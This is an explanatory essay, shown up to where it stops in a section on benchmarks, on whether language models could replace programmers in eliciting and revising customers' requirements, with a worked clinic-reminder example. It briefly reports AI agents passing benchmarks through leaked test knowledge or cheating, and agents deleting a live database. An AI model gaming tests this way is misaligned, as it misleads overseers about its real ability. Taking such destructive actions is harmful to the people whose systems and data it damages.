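# Could large language models replace human programmers in turning customers' changing requirements into software, and how soon?

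## How customers and programmers arrive at working software, and what replacing the programmer would mean

Bespoke software is software built for one customer, such as a booking system for a clinic, a stock program for a warehouse, or a tool that turns a company's invoices into the layout its accountants like. The customer is the person or organisation that wants the software and decides whether it is acceptable. Many customers cannot program, so they take their request to an implementer, who turns it into working software and revises it when they complain. Until recently, every implementer was a human programmer or a team of them.

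A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including program code. A coding agent is an LLM with tools that let it read files, edit code, and run programs and tests over many steps. Coding agents can write code, but programmers also do a lot of other work, much of it in conversation with the customer.

### What passes between customer and programmer

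A requirement is something the customer needs the software to do or respect, whether or not anyone has said so. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's reference work on accepted practice in software engineering, defines it as "a property that must be exhibited to solve a real-world problem". A specification is a written description of how the software must behave, precise enough to build and test against. Projects get into trouble when the specification doesn't match the requirements. According to the Society, the usual causes are incompleteness, when a need never reaches the engineers, and ambiguity, when it reaches them in words that can mean several things. Engineers therefore try to find out requirements the customer has not stated, which is called elicitation. They do it by asking, by watching people work, by doing the work themselves for a while, or by showing a rough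 draft.

The Society also distinguishes between the clients who pay for the software, the customers who decide whether it goes into service, and the users who work with it. One person may be all three in a small business, but in a hospital they are different people who want different things, and somebody has to notice when those wishes conflict.

For decades the official remedy was the waterfall model, in which a project finishes its written requirements, then its design, then its code. *Iterative and Incremental Development* (Larman and Basili, 2003) traces how the software trade came to distrust this model. Winston Royce's 1970 article became the standard citation for the waterfall, but in it he recommended building a new kind of system twice and delivering the second version. The team behind the space shuttle's main flight software went through 17 iterations in 31 months because the requirements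 kept changing during development. The US Department of Defense held its contractors to a specify-then-build standard, but loosened its rules at the end of 1987 and encouraged iterative work from 1994. A 1999 review of a $37 billion sample of earlier defence projects found that 75% failed or were never used, and only 2% were used without extensive modification. In 2001 seventeen advocates of short cycles met in Utah and came up with the label "agile".

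Larman and Basili are advocates too, and they give no matching failure rate for iterative defence projects, so their evidence doesn't show that the waterfall caused the whole 75%. The reasons for not relying on a complete specification up front are more persuasive than that figure. David Parnas and Paul Clements wrote in 1986 that users seldom know exactly what they want and cannot articulate all they know, that many details surface only during the building, that people can master only so much complexity, and that the outside world changes the requirements anyway. They liked the ideal of a complete specification but gave it up as impractical. Brooks (1987), in *No Silver Bullet*, went further and held that no client, even with an engineer's help, can specify a modern product completely and correctly "before trying some versions of the product". This is a judgement from long experience, not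 a measured result, but the trade has largely accepted it. Programmers and customers now commonly work in rounds of request, implementation, trial by the customer and feedback.

### Appointment reminders for a clinic

For example, the manager of a small clinic might tell a programmer that patients keep forgetting their appointments, and ask whether the computer could text them the day before. The manager gives no other details, so the programmer asks where the appointments are kept (in an online calendar), whether the clinic has everyone's mobile number (nearly everyone's) and what "the day before" means (24 hours, the manager supposes). The programmer then proposes a small program that checks the calendar every hour and texts anyone whose appointment is 24 hours away. The programmer builds it, tests it on a few made-up patients and sends the manager a sample text.

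The second round starts when the manager looks at the sample text on a phone and starts typing a reply without thinking. Patients will do the same, and nobody will read their replies, so the manager now wants a reply of "cancel" to free the slot in the calendar. The manager discovered this requirement only by seeing a draft. Questions at the start might well have missed it, because the manager had not yet pictured the text arriving.

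In the third round, the clinic tries the program on real patients. After a few days, one of them calls, upset that a reminder mentioning a counselling session lit up on a phone on the family's kitchen table. Nobody had told the programmer that reminders must not reveal the reason for a visit, because the clinic took this for granted. The programmer had copied the appointment's title from the calendar because it seemed helpful. Someone who had worked for clinics before might have asked about this. The programmer shortens the message to the clinic's name and the appointment time.

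Then the clinic's owner hears about cancelling by text and wants the program to charge patients who cancel with less than 24 hours' notice. But the reminder goes out 24 hours before the appointment, so every patient who replies to it is already late. Neither the owner nor the manager has noticed that this rule conflicts with what the manager asked for two rounds ago. A programmer who simply coded the rule would produce a program that charged everyone who cancelled by text. This programmer explains the conflict and suggests either waiving the fee for cancellations by text or sending the reminder earlier. The owner and the manager decide to send it 48 hours ahead.

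That change breaks something that used to work, which programmers call a regression. A patient who rang on Wednesday morning to book a Thursday afternoon appointment used to get a text on Wednesday afternoon. The program now looks for appointments 48 hours away, and this one was not yet in the calendar 48 hours beforehand, so no text goes out. In the fifth round, the manager reports that patients who book at short notice are not getting texts. This is corrective feedback, a report that something already requested does not work, rather than a new request. The programmer restores the day-before text for short-notice bookings, adds an automatic test to catch the problem if a later change causes it again, and reruns the older tests. Two weeks later, the manager accepts the software.

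The software then needs maintenance, because the clinic will change its calendar or its fee, or open a second branch. Brooks observed that all successful software gets changed, partly because users who like it invent new uses for it and partly because the machines and laws around it change. Whoever makes the changes can run the code to see what it does, but it is harder to find out what somebody meant it to do, which is one reason the IEEE Computer Society gives for keeping a record of requirements.

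In a round, the implementer interprets the request, asks about the gaps, proposes a solution, builds and tests it, shows it to the customer, revises it after feedback and preserves what already worked. None of the clinic's five rounds depended on writing difficult code.

The same thing happens in real projects. In Stack Overflow's *The hardest part of building software is not coding, it's requirements* (2023), a programmer recalls working on terms and conditions for online shops. Buyers could switch to another product late in the process and override the correct terms, which broke a requirement the client had signed. The programmer asked the senior executive who had requested the option whether to remove it. The executive answered, "That will never happen." A few weeks before launch, the client's tester reported the override as a defect. The same programmer describes a plan to survey people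 about COVID symptoms by text message. The programmer asked what should happen when an answer matched none of the options. After enough such questions, the team dropped the project. The programmer counts that as a success, though no test of finished code would detect it.

### Three claims about replacement

People who argue over whether AI will replace programmers often mean different things. Some mean that the model writes the code while a programmer directs it, which is already common. JetBrains (2026), which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports lower daily use, at 37% in April, up from 14% the year before. Its respondents also included students, academic researchers and executives.

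In *These are the days of miracle and wonder*, Cooper divides the work among an analyst, who talks to the customer, a designer, a programmer, who decides how the program should work, and a coder, who writes it out. The agent does the coder's work and some research. Cooper asked an agent to design a checking tool for Brighter, a mature software library. The first design missed several levels at which users configure the library, so Cooper explained them. The second was better but failed to connect with an existing component. Cooper explained that too, and the third "looks better". The feedback came in rounds, as it did at the clinic, but Cooper could name the component the agent had overlooked, while the clinic's manager could say only that some patients were hearing nothing.

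Programmers who direct coding agents may check little of the code themselves. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figures are best treated as rough. Even a programmer who hardly reads the code still decides what to ask for and when to stop.

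Role replacement would go further: the model would do the whole job and deal with the customer directly, with no programmer directing or checking it. The current dispute is over whether and when this will happen. A commenter on *English is a terrible programming language and other reasons* described a programmer's job as a box that takes in instructions as text and puts out code changes, documentation and "requests for more detailed requirements". A model that only turned instructions into code would be doing just part of that job. Some customers already work without a programmer on a small scale. *Specification based programming* (2026) mentions business experts who aren't programmers using LLMs to make minimal viable products, or bare first versions, which is the stage the clinic had reached after round one.

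The phrase "vibe coding" makes these two claims easy to confuse. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined it in February 2025. Communications of the ACM's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* describes the method as saying in plain English what the software should do, running what the model returns, pasting in any error message, and forgetting about the code. The phrase covers both Karpathy, who is a programmer, and the clinic's manager, who would be working without one.

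Another claim is that the occupation will shrink or end. In the same article, Matt Welsh expects the traditional idea of writing a program to die out, while Tim O'Reilly answers that earlier shifts in programming left more programmers than before. Neither outcome requires role replacement or follows from it. The occupation could shrink with programmers still in charge, if one of them with a set of agents did the work of three. It could also grow even if many customers stopped needing programmers. Brooks noted that in 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer could afford $250,000 more for a custom payroll program, whereas the buyer of a $50,000 office machine in the 1980s bought a package and changed the payroll procedure to suit it. If models make custom software cheap, some of those customers may want it again, and some may hire people to maintain it.

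### What would count as success

Role replacement succeeds for a given kind of software if customers working only with a model get software they find acceptable, at a cost and effort they will tolerate, about as reliably as they do from human programmers.

"Acceptable" means more than passing tests. Verification checks that software meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets the customer's actual need. Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* gives the computer scientist Barry Boehm's version of these checks as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" The clinic's first program would have passed verification, since it sent its texts at 24 hours as agreed, but it failed validation because it did not do what the clinic needed. Writing requirements as test cases can help. In an unambiguous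 example from the IEEE Computer Society, an account holds $500, the customer asks a cash machine for $100, and the machine must pay out $100 and leave $400. But a case nobody thought of has no test, and the Society acknowledges that such tests do not by themselves make requirements complete.

The customer's initial approval is not quite enough either. *How Might Generative AI Change Programming?* offers a thought experiment in which every hashmap (a structure for finding items quickly) in a program is replaced with a plain array. The program would still do the same things, though perhaps unpleasantly slowly. Very few non-programmers would have thought to specify hashmaps, but they would at least notice the slowness. They might not notice a security hole until somebody exploited it, so the customer's judgement of the software has to hold up after months of use.

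In *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, Berry collects estimates of what it costs to correct a mistaken requirement. Compared with correcting it during requirements work, the median cost is 5 times as high during design, 10 times during coding and about 50 times during testing. Suppose programmers write code at a cost of C before anyone knows what the customer wants. If a tenth of it must change, at ten times the cost of having written it correctly, the corrections cost 10 × 0.1C = C, and the total doubles to 2C. Berry concludes that programmers should wait for the full requirements, but Brooks thought no client could supply them. The estimates behind the medians date from 1981 to 2003, when people corrected code by hand. Berry expects generated code to cost even more to correct, because a person must first study it. But if an agent makes the corrections, much of the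 remaining burden falls on the customer: the hours spent trying drafts and explaining what is wrong with them, and the harm done when a fault reaches real patients. Hiring a programmer may still make sense for a manager who would otherwise need forty rounds to settle something the programmer would have settled with one good question.

The answer will also differ between a clinic's reminders, a company's payroll and a missile-defence system, so a predicted date for one doesn't apply to the others. A model's reliability should be compared with that of human programmers, who can do badly, as the defence projects show. It also matters whether customers can notice failures. If a model serves nine clinics in ten well, the tenth still has to discover that its software doesn't meet its needs, and its manager, who cannot read the code, can judge the software only by the trial.

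## The argument that vague requirements are no barrier, and the objections to it

People who think programmers are safe from LLMs often point out that customers don't know what they want, and so couldn't tell a model what to build. The argument on the other side starts from the same observation. It has four premises:

1. Customers give human programmers vague and changing requirements, and through feedback they often get acceptable software anyway.
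2. An implementer therefore doesn't need a complete specification.
3. The implementer's part consists of steps that people can identify, such as asking questions, building a draft and revising it.
4. An LLM can do each of these steps well and cheaply enough, or will be able to.

If all four are true, the customer can do without the programmer.

In *On the success of ‘natural language programming’*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on AI agents, agrees that English is ambiguous but argues that people can still program in it, because "almost all programs are already specified in natural language". Programmers fill gaps using common sense and their knowledge of similar projects, and they ask questions, such as whether a "daily average" should be the mean or the median. People have always built software through repeated clarification, though critics of LLMs tend to count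 each extra round as a failure. The argument is harder to make for a customer working alone, because in Brooker's account of vibe coding the person talking to the model is a developer.

How often customers end up with acceptable software is also less certain than the argument implies. In *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise*, a developer recalls a 1995 report by the Standish Group in which almost a third of software projects were cancelled and only one in six finished on time and on budget. A model would not have to do very well to match that record. The developer, however, concludes that projects succeeded when experienced people talked to each other and ignored the parts of the specification that were plainly wrong, and that removing those people would bring back the results of the 1990s. But the same account attributes the failures to passing a specification down a long chain of people,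 with small errors growing at each link. A customer who talks to a model and tries the result an hour later has a shorter chain. The warning applies better to a customer who runs whatever the model returns and never goes back to it.

### A proposed workflow and the routing problem

In 2023, soon after OpenAI demonstrated its model GPT-4, commenters on an online forum argued over whether programming would become an unskilled job. One described how a model could do the work. The customer describes a feature in plain English, for instance that an app must take one-click payments from the shopping-cart screen. The AI turns this into a series of screens and revises them with the customer until the customer is happy. Next, the AI writes a set of tests, which the customer can review, and builds stand-ins for the outside services the product will use. Then it writes the product, runs the tests and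 adjusts the code until they pass.

Coding agents now do the last part of this routinely, but the same AI writes both the tests and the code. Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, warn that one interpretation of an ambiguous requirement can spread at once through code, tests and documentation. If a model took "the day before" to mean 24 hours, its tests would check for 24 hours and pass. The workflow also lacks a trial of the finished product. The customer approves screens before the AI builds it, but some of the clinic's complaints surfaced only in live use. A trial is easy to add, so its absence is not a reason to reject the idea.

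A sceptic in the discussion conceded that such a process could produce a standard online shop without anyone looking at the code, but raised the harder case of a customer who needs a program for a complicated scheduling or routing problem with its own special conditions. The sceptic guessed that fewer than 1% of people could describe a routing problem in formal terms, and asked whether the customer was supposed to give the AI vague specifications and hope for the best. The proposer replied that the customer could ask the AI about routing algorithms, work out an approach with it, and only then tell it to build the program. The proposer accepted that this would not be unskilled work, since it would need somebody able to learn, understand and make sensible decisions, but said that person would not be programming in today's sense.

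A bakery's dispatcher knows which streets are too narrow for the vans and which cafés must have their bread by six. Programmers have always had the job of turning this knowledge into a quantity to minimise under a list of constraints. A model could take over that job without the dispatcher learning the vocabulary. The dispatcher would still have to settle some trade-offs, such as whether a shorter total distance is worth giving one driver all the worst rounds, but that is also true with a human programmer. Judging the result is harder. A dispatcher will spot a van sent down an impossible street, but may never find out that every route is 15% longer than it needs to be. A good programmer would compare the program with a known method before handing it over. A model could do that too, but it would have to do it unprompted, because the dispatcher wouldn't know to ask.

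The sceptic also insisted that generated code will never be perfect, so someone competent must look for bugs, and compared this to self-driving cars. The proposer answered that humans are already worse than AI at finding bugs. Whether or not that is true, human programmers don't write perfect code either.

### Who makes the request precise

Gorman (2025) argues in *The Future of Software Development Is Software Developers* that the hard part of programming comes before any code exists, when woolly, ambiguous and contradictory human thinking has to be turned into something logically precise. Gorman says this has been hard since punched cards and remains so with language models, because it depends on "knowing exactly what to ask for".

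Someone or something has to make the request precise, but that doesn't mean the customer must do it once the programmer has gone. The clinic's manager never knew exactly what to ask for, and the programmer supplied the precision, partly by asking and partly by guessing and being corrected. Gorman has described the implementer's hardest task, and a model that took the job would have to do it too, but the description doesn't settle whether a model can.

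Frederick Brooks's *No Silver Bullet*, the paper usually cited on this side, is about the same difficulty. Brooks divides the difficulties of software into accidental ones, which come from the tools of the day, and essential ones, which belong to the problem. Reserving and releasing computer memory by hand is an accidental difficulty, since many programming languages now do it automatically, while deciding what should happen when a patient cancels late is an essential one. Better tools can remove only accidental difficulties, which limits how much they can speed up the work. If a fraction *a* of the work is accidental and a tool eliminates it, the rest takes 1 − *a* of the original time, and the speed-up is 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain therefore requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths, and Brooks doubted that it was.

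In *Let's talk about LLMs*, a programmer applies this to code generation. Brooks's rule of thumb for scheduling allots a sixth of the time to coding. If a model wrote the code instantly, the whole job would go 1/(1 − 1/6), or 1.2, times as fast. The programmer reports spending most working days finding out what people want, testing prototypes and preparing the next version, and sees little to gain from writing code faster.

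The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that people still do everything except the coding. If the model also talks to the customer, tests the prototype and prepares the next version, the limit on the gains no longer applies. The formula therefore shows only how much a model can help a programmer. Ruling out replacement would require a separate argument that machines can't do the essential work.

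Brooks noted that people had been predicting "automatic programming", meaning programs generated from a statement of the problem, for almost 40 years. It had worked in a few areas, such as sorting data and solving differential equations, where a handful of numbers describe the problem and there are explicit rules for choosing among many methods of solution. He found it hard even to imagine how anyone could extend this to ordinary software. LLMs provide a good part of that extension, because they accept requests in everyday language from almost any field.

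His account of requirements has held up much better, and both sides can use it. He considered the builder's most important service to a client to be "the iterative extraction and refinement of the product requirements", which counts against the view that a fast coder is nearly a programmer. But he recommended doing this by building quick prototypes, which show the main functions and skip the exceptions, and letting the client react. In 1986 each prototype took a programmer days or weeks. If a model can produce one in minutes, a customer can react to many more of them, and trying them can reveal some of what programmers used to find out by skilful questioning, as happened when the manager started typing a reply to the clinic's sample text without needing to be questioned.

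### Knowing the customer's business

Brief requirements create a different problem. *Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1988) lists five myths about machines that write programs, and *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (Rich and Waters, 1992) returns to the subject. Both criticize what they call the "cocktail party" description of the future, in which a customer who knows only the business writes a brief requirement and a machine that knows only programming returns an efficient program.

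Rich and Waters argued that this can't work, because people can describe something briefly only to a listener who already knows the subject. When a large company needs a new accounting system, a manager writes a short, vague request. An accounting expert expands it into detailed requirements that other accountants could check, a systems analyst who knows both fields turns those into a specification, and a programmer writes the code. Someone who knows nothing about programming never deals directly with someone who knows nothing about accounting. A machine that replaced everyone below the manager would have to be an expert in accounting, and a machine for all customers would have to be an expert in everything. Rich and Waters saw no sign that AI was close to this. They concluded that designers had to give up one of three aims: talking directly to the customer, working in every field, or needing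 no human help.

That was a fair judgement in 1992, but it is much weaker against systems trained on text from nearly every field, including accounting. Aalto University's *Automated Software Engineering Myth*, a teaching page that discusses LLMs, repeats the old list and maintains that full automation is still a myth, partly because customers and engineers learn about the problem while they work on it. What they learn is often specific to one workplace. A model's training text can cover the general rules of bookkeeping and a clinic's need for privacy, but it can't include the fact that this company's Leeds office enters its refunds twice if nobody has written that down. A newly hired programmer doesn't know about the refunds either, but can overhear colleagues mention them.

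Sirqueira and Faciroli argue more broadly that LLMs do not negotiate requirements, infer an organisation's unstated aims or resolve conflicting wishes, and that good human specifications will therefore matter more as models become more capable. They offer little direct evidence. The clearest figures they cite come from an experiment on regulatory compliance, in which GPT-4's accuracy rose from about 41% to 81% when it received whole paragraphs instead of isolated sentences. This is good evidence that models need context, but it doesn't show that a software engineer has to provide it. GPT-4 is also an old model by now.

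Rich and Waters argued that requirements can never be complete in practice. Their example is a cash machine. It is easy to say that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, picks an account and receives the money. A complete requirement would also have to fix the layout of each screen, protect the passwords from the bank's own staff, set a response time, and state what happens after every possible error by the user, the machine, the central computer or the telephone line. They compared requirements with contracts, which also leave things out and work only when both parties make a good-faith effort towards a common aim. They wrote that an automatic system, like a human programmer, would have to make reasonable assumptions about whatever the customer left unsaid and explain them so that the customer could correct them.

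So they required the machine to have knowledge, act in good faith and hold a conversation, but they did not require a complete specification. Good faith is necessary because an implementer can satisfy every written word and still produce something useless, which Sirqueira and Faciroli call "Specification Overfitting". A programmer who coded the clinic owner's cancellation fee exactly as stated would have made this mistake.

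### How much information a short request can carry

In *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why*, a programmer with more than two decades of experience makes the point with information theory. Many different pages would fit a request for "a login page". Asking for a blue button and two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity after the password, narrows the range, but it leaves open the shade of blue and whether the second proof is a text message, a fingerprint or a hardware key. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed that nobody can in general compress a message below its information content without losing some of it. So however good the model is, somebody has to supply every detail that distinguishes the wanted page from the others, and for a large system that could take as much writing as the code.

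Shannon's limit sets how much information must arrive, but not when or from where. Suppose a program depends on 20 independent yes-or-no decisions, so it has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible versions. Singling out one version takes 20 answers. But if the customer cares about only four of the decisions, 2¹⁶ of the versions are acceptable, and four answers are enough.

Conventions reduce the work further. Suppose the usual choice suits the customer 90% of the time for each decision that matters. An implementer who always makes the usual choice and asks nothing will get all four decisions right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). With 40 decisions, that falls to about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰), so the first draft will almost certainly contain a mistake. On average, however, only four of the 40 choices will be wrong, and the customer can correct those in later rounds. The programmer who put forward the information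 argument accepts that conventions shorten specifications in practice, as when a customer asks for a payment page like a well-known company's, but objects that information about anything unusual still has to come from somewhere. That is true, but a human implementer needs the same information.

The argument therefore favours the human only where the human can get information that the model can't. For example, a programmer who spends a morning at the clinic's reception desk will see that patients often give a daughter's phone number, while a model has only what the manager types or uploads.

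Corrections in later rounds also depend on the customer noticing what is wrong. A customer will complain about the wrong blue the same day, but may not notice a missing security check. The same programmer observes that security, speed and legal compliance are the hardest requirements to state or verify. An instruction to build a secure system and make no mistakes contains almost no information. These requirements also multiply as software grows. It matters little if a site with a hundred visitors a day goes down, but a site with ten million has to keep uptime promises, comply with data-protection law and maintain old features that some users still rely on. Defaults and feedback are therefore a good answer for small software whose faults are easy to see, but where faults are hard to notice, the default has to be right the first time.

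### Understanding that nobody has written down

It might also be impossible to split the job into steps. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that a programmer's main product is a "theory" of the program, rather than the program itself. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory means being able to do something and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has this theory can say what each part of the code corresponds to in the world, why the code is as it is, and how best to change it to meet a new demand. Naur thought that no document could contain this knowledge and that no fixed sequence of actions could produce it.

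His main evidence was the history of a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the machine. Group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. Group B received the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's simple structure, although the documentation described at length the facilities to use instead. Members of group A saw the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, a member of group A found the original structure still visible but "made entirely ineffective" by shapeless additions.

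A model that begins each session with nothing but the code and its documents is in much the same position as those later programmers. If Naur was right, each of its changes may work at first, while the software gradually becomes harder to change. A customer who can't read code would see only that new requests took longer and broke more things. This is a serious problem for software that has to last, and a test with a single request can't detect it.

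Naur went further and held that the theory is "inextricably bound to human beings". His cases don't support that, because they show only that some people with documents did worse than other people with experience, and in 1985 there was no machine to compare with either group. His criteria don't involve biology, and one can test a model by asking it to explain a program, justify its design and extend it twenty times, and then checking the state of the code. Replacing programmers also doesn't require a fixed sequence of steps, and the clinic's programmer didn't follow one either. A model has to be able to carry out the tasks in whatever order the conversation requires.

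Naur also advised that when a program's makers have gone, a new team should discard the code and solve the problem afresh, which he thought would probably take no more work than recovering the lost theory. This becomes more attractive if code takes little work to produce, and a model could rewrite a small program whenever it became a mess. But a rewrite must preserve everything the customer found out in earlier rounds. If the rule that reminders must not mention the reason for a visit exists only as a line in the old code, it could easily be lost in the next version.

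### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), two Princeton computer scientists, make the best-developed recent case against replacement in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. They agree that AI has largely taken over the building. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the bottleneck lies in deciding and delivering, and in the understanding that both require.

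They also make the stronger claim that these parts of the work will resist automation however capable models become. They argue that deciding will resist it because firms compete. Once a firm can leave a decision to AI, so can its rivals, and the decision stops being an advantage. People then move on to harder decisions, which never run out because software keeps getting more complex.

This is plausible for a company that sells software. It fits the clinic badly, because the clinic isn't trying to beat other clinics at sending reminders and will stop making decisions about them once they work. The clinic's owner and manager also already made the decisions. When the cancellation fee conflicted with the reminders, they chose the 48-hour notice. The programmer's contribution was noticing that they had a decision to make. If a model can do that, people can still make all the decisions without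 a programmer, and whether a model can do it is still a question of capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor think delivery will stay with people because a team has to answer for what it ships. With today's unreliable AI, shipping important code that nobody has fully tested or understood would threaten the team and its customers. Even if AI becomes reliable, they argue, society can choose to keep humans accountable through norms, law and policy, and liability law and industry-specific regulation already do much of this. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who supervises and controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. Some critics think companies will find such supervision too expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that incidents such as agents deleting a company's live database make the news because they are unusual, but they admit that nobody has good data on how common poorly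 supervised use is.

Part of this is again about capability, since better models could fix unreliability. The rest shows that somebody has to be accountable, but not that it has to be a programmer. The clinic is accountable to its patients no matter who wrote its software. If it works alone with a model, it loses a person to share the blame, someone it can call at night, refuse to pay or sue. A hospital may well think that worth a programmer's fee, or have a regulator who insists on a programmer. A shop that wants a better stock list probably won't. Accountability is therefore a reason to expect replacement to come late or never for some kinds of software, but only a weak reason to expect this for all software.

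Narayanan and Kapoor consider a future in which, for example, people trained in law make legal software themselves, but they don't expect this to happen. They write that the programming languages Fortran, COBOL and SQL all arrived with hopes of opening programming to everyone, which never happened because people lacked skilled judgement, not knowledge of the notation. Rich and Waters gave a different account, in which Fortran dramatically increased the number of scientists who could use computers without hiring a programmer, and spreadsheets "succeeded admirably" in letting users get results by themselves. They added that maintaining a complex spreadsheet is very much like maintaining a program. Customers have therefore taken over many small jobs before, but some of them became programmers by doing so. To replace programmers fully, language models would have to let customers get software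 without doing a programmer's work themselves.

### What a proof can guarantee

If neither the customer nor a programmer reads the code, something else has to check it. The most rigorous method is formal verification, in which someone states a property of a program in mathematical language and proves that the program has it for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing these proofs an ideal job for LLMs. It doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model must try again. Kleppmann would prefer such a proof to having people review AI-written code.

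Brooks dismissed verification in 1986 partly because it took so much work that only a few substantial programs had ever been verified. That objection is now much weaker. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries (collections of ready-made code that other programs use). The proofs ran to 180 million lines. Smith (2026) observes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that this kind of checking had been too expensive for almost everyone.

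The proofs cover 239 points of entry into the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they establish that, within a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system, the compiled programs would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project converts existing fuzz tests, which feed a program strange inputs to see whether it breaks, into formal specifications. Claude then proved them, and in the process found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

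This would help a customer who works alone. Practically every customer needs software that doesn't crash, though hardly any say so, and memory errors are among the invisible faults that customer feedback would never correct. But the project could get its specifications without asking anyone, because programmers had already written the tests. Claude also proved that one piece of the Linux operating system follows the published standard for a compression format, but no such standard exists for what a particular clinic wants.

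Even perfect verification, as Brooks pointed out, establishes only that a program meets its specification. Claude could have proved that the clinic's first program met its specification, and a patient's family would still have read about the counselling. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the same problem in proofs for cryptography. Most of the human work went into the statements and definitions, which people had to review over dozens of rounds because no proof can guarantee that a formal statement matches what somebody meant by it. For a full cryptographic protocol, this review can mean reading a thousand lines of formal notation, which the clinic's manager can't do.

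Software can make this easier for the customer. Brooker describes a system built by colleagues that translates a written policy into formal rules and restates them in plain language for the customer to confirm. It also looks for contradictions between the rules and generates sample cases to review. Such a system might well have caught the conflict over the cancellation fee, since it would have had both rules to compare. It could not have found a contradiction with a rule that nobody had mentioned, such as the one about privacy. To uncover such a rule, someone has to ask the right question or try the program on real patients.

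### What argument cannot settle

None of these objections shows that an implementer needs a complete specification. Some of the best reasons to think no implementer has ever had one come from Brooks and from Rich and Waters, whom people often cite against automation.

It can't show how well a model notices conflicts, supplies unstated requirements and keeps a design coherent, which is what the fourth premise is about. Doing each step well is also not enough, because mistakes accumulate. Suppose a round consists of seven steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. The chance of getting through five rounds, or 35 steps, without a mistake is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. If the customer notices nine in ten mistakes and the model repairs those, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting fault, and the chance of faultless software rises to 0.998³⁵, or about 93%. If the customer notices only half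 the mistakes, the chance is 0.99³⁵, or about 70%.

The percentages are invented, real mistakes are not independent of each other, and some would be too small for the customer to mind. But the calculation shows that the outcome depends heavily on how often the model goes wrong over several rounds and how often a customer who can't read code notices. These rates will differ between a reminder program and a payroll program, and can only be found by measuring them.

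## Tests in which the model gets the whole job description at the start

The easiest of these rates to measure is how often a model builds working software when it gets the full request at the start and the request never changes. Tests of this kind leave out finding out what the customer wants. At the clinic, they would cover only what the programmer did after agreeing with the manager on what to build.

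In most of these tests, researchers put a coding agent in an isolated computer environment, give it a written task and perhaps some existing code, and let it work until it stops or runs out of time or money. They then grade the result by running automatic tests that the agent never saw or by having people inspect it. They hide the automatic tests because an agent that could read them might write code that passes them and does nothing else.

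### SWE-bench Verified and its retirement

From August 2024, AI companies announcing a new model usually gave its score on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the benchmark as 500 tasks, each taken from a GitHub issue (a posted fault report or request) in one of 12 public projects written in Python. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix. It solves the task only if its code passes every hidden test. Some of these tests fail until the agent fixes the issue. Others passed beforehand and must still pass, which catches fixes that break something else.

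OpenAI, which had published the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

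In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One issue, for example, is a request to make a diagram tool read the notes in a program that say what type of data each variable holds. The hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the issue. One task describes a single missing solution to a type of equation, but its tests also cover two other issues that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

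About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500, are flawed. If none of them could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best model was already at 80.9%. Gains beyond 84% would come mainly from prior exposure to what the tests required, and some models had that exposure. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a setting from the project's later release notes that the tests required but the issue didn't spell out. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of one task and its official solution from the task's identification number alone. The projects are public, so their code had ended up in the models' training data.

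Agents can also score well on a test without having the skill it is meant to measure. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it wasn't meant to have, and gives SWE-bench Verified as one example. DebugML, whose software searches records of agents' work for misbehaviour, found widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark.

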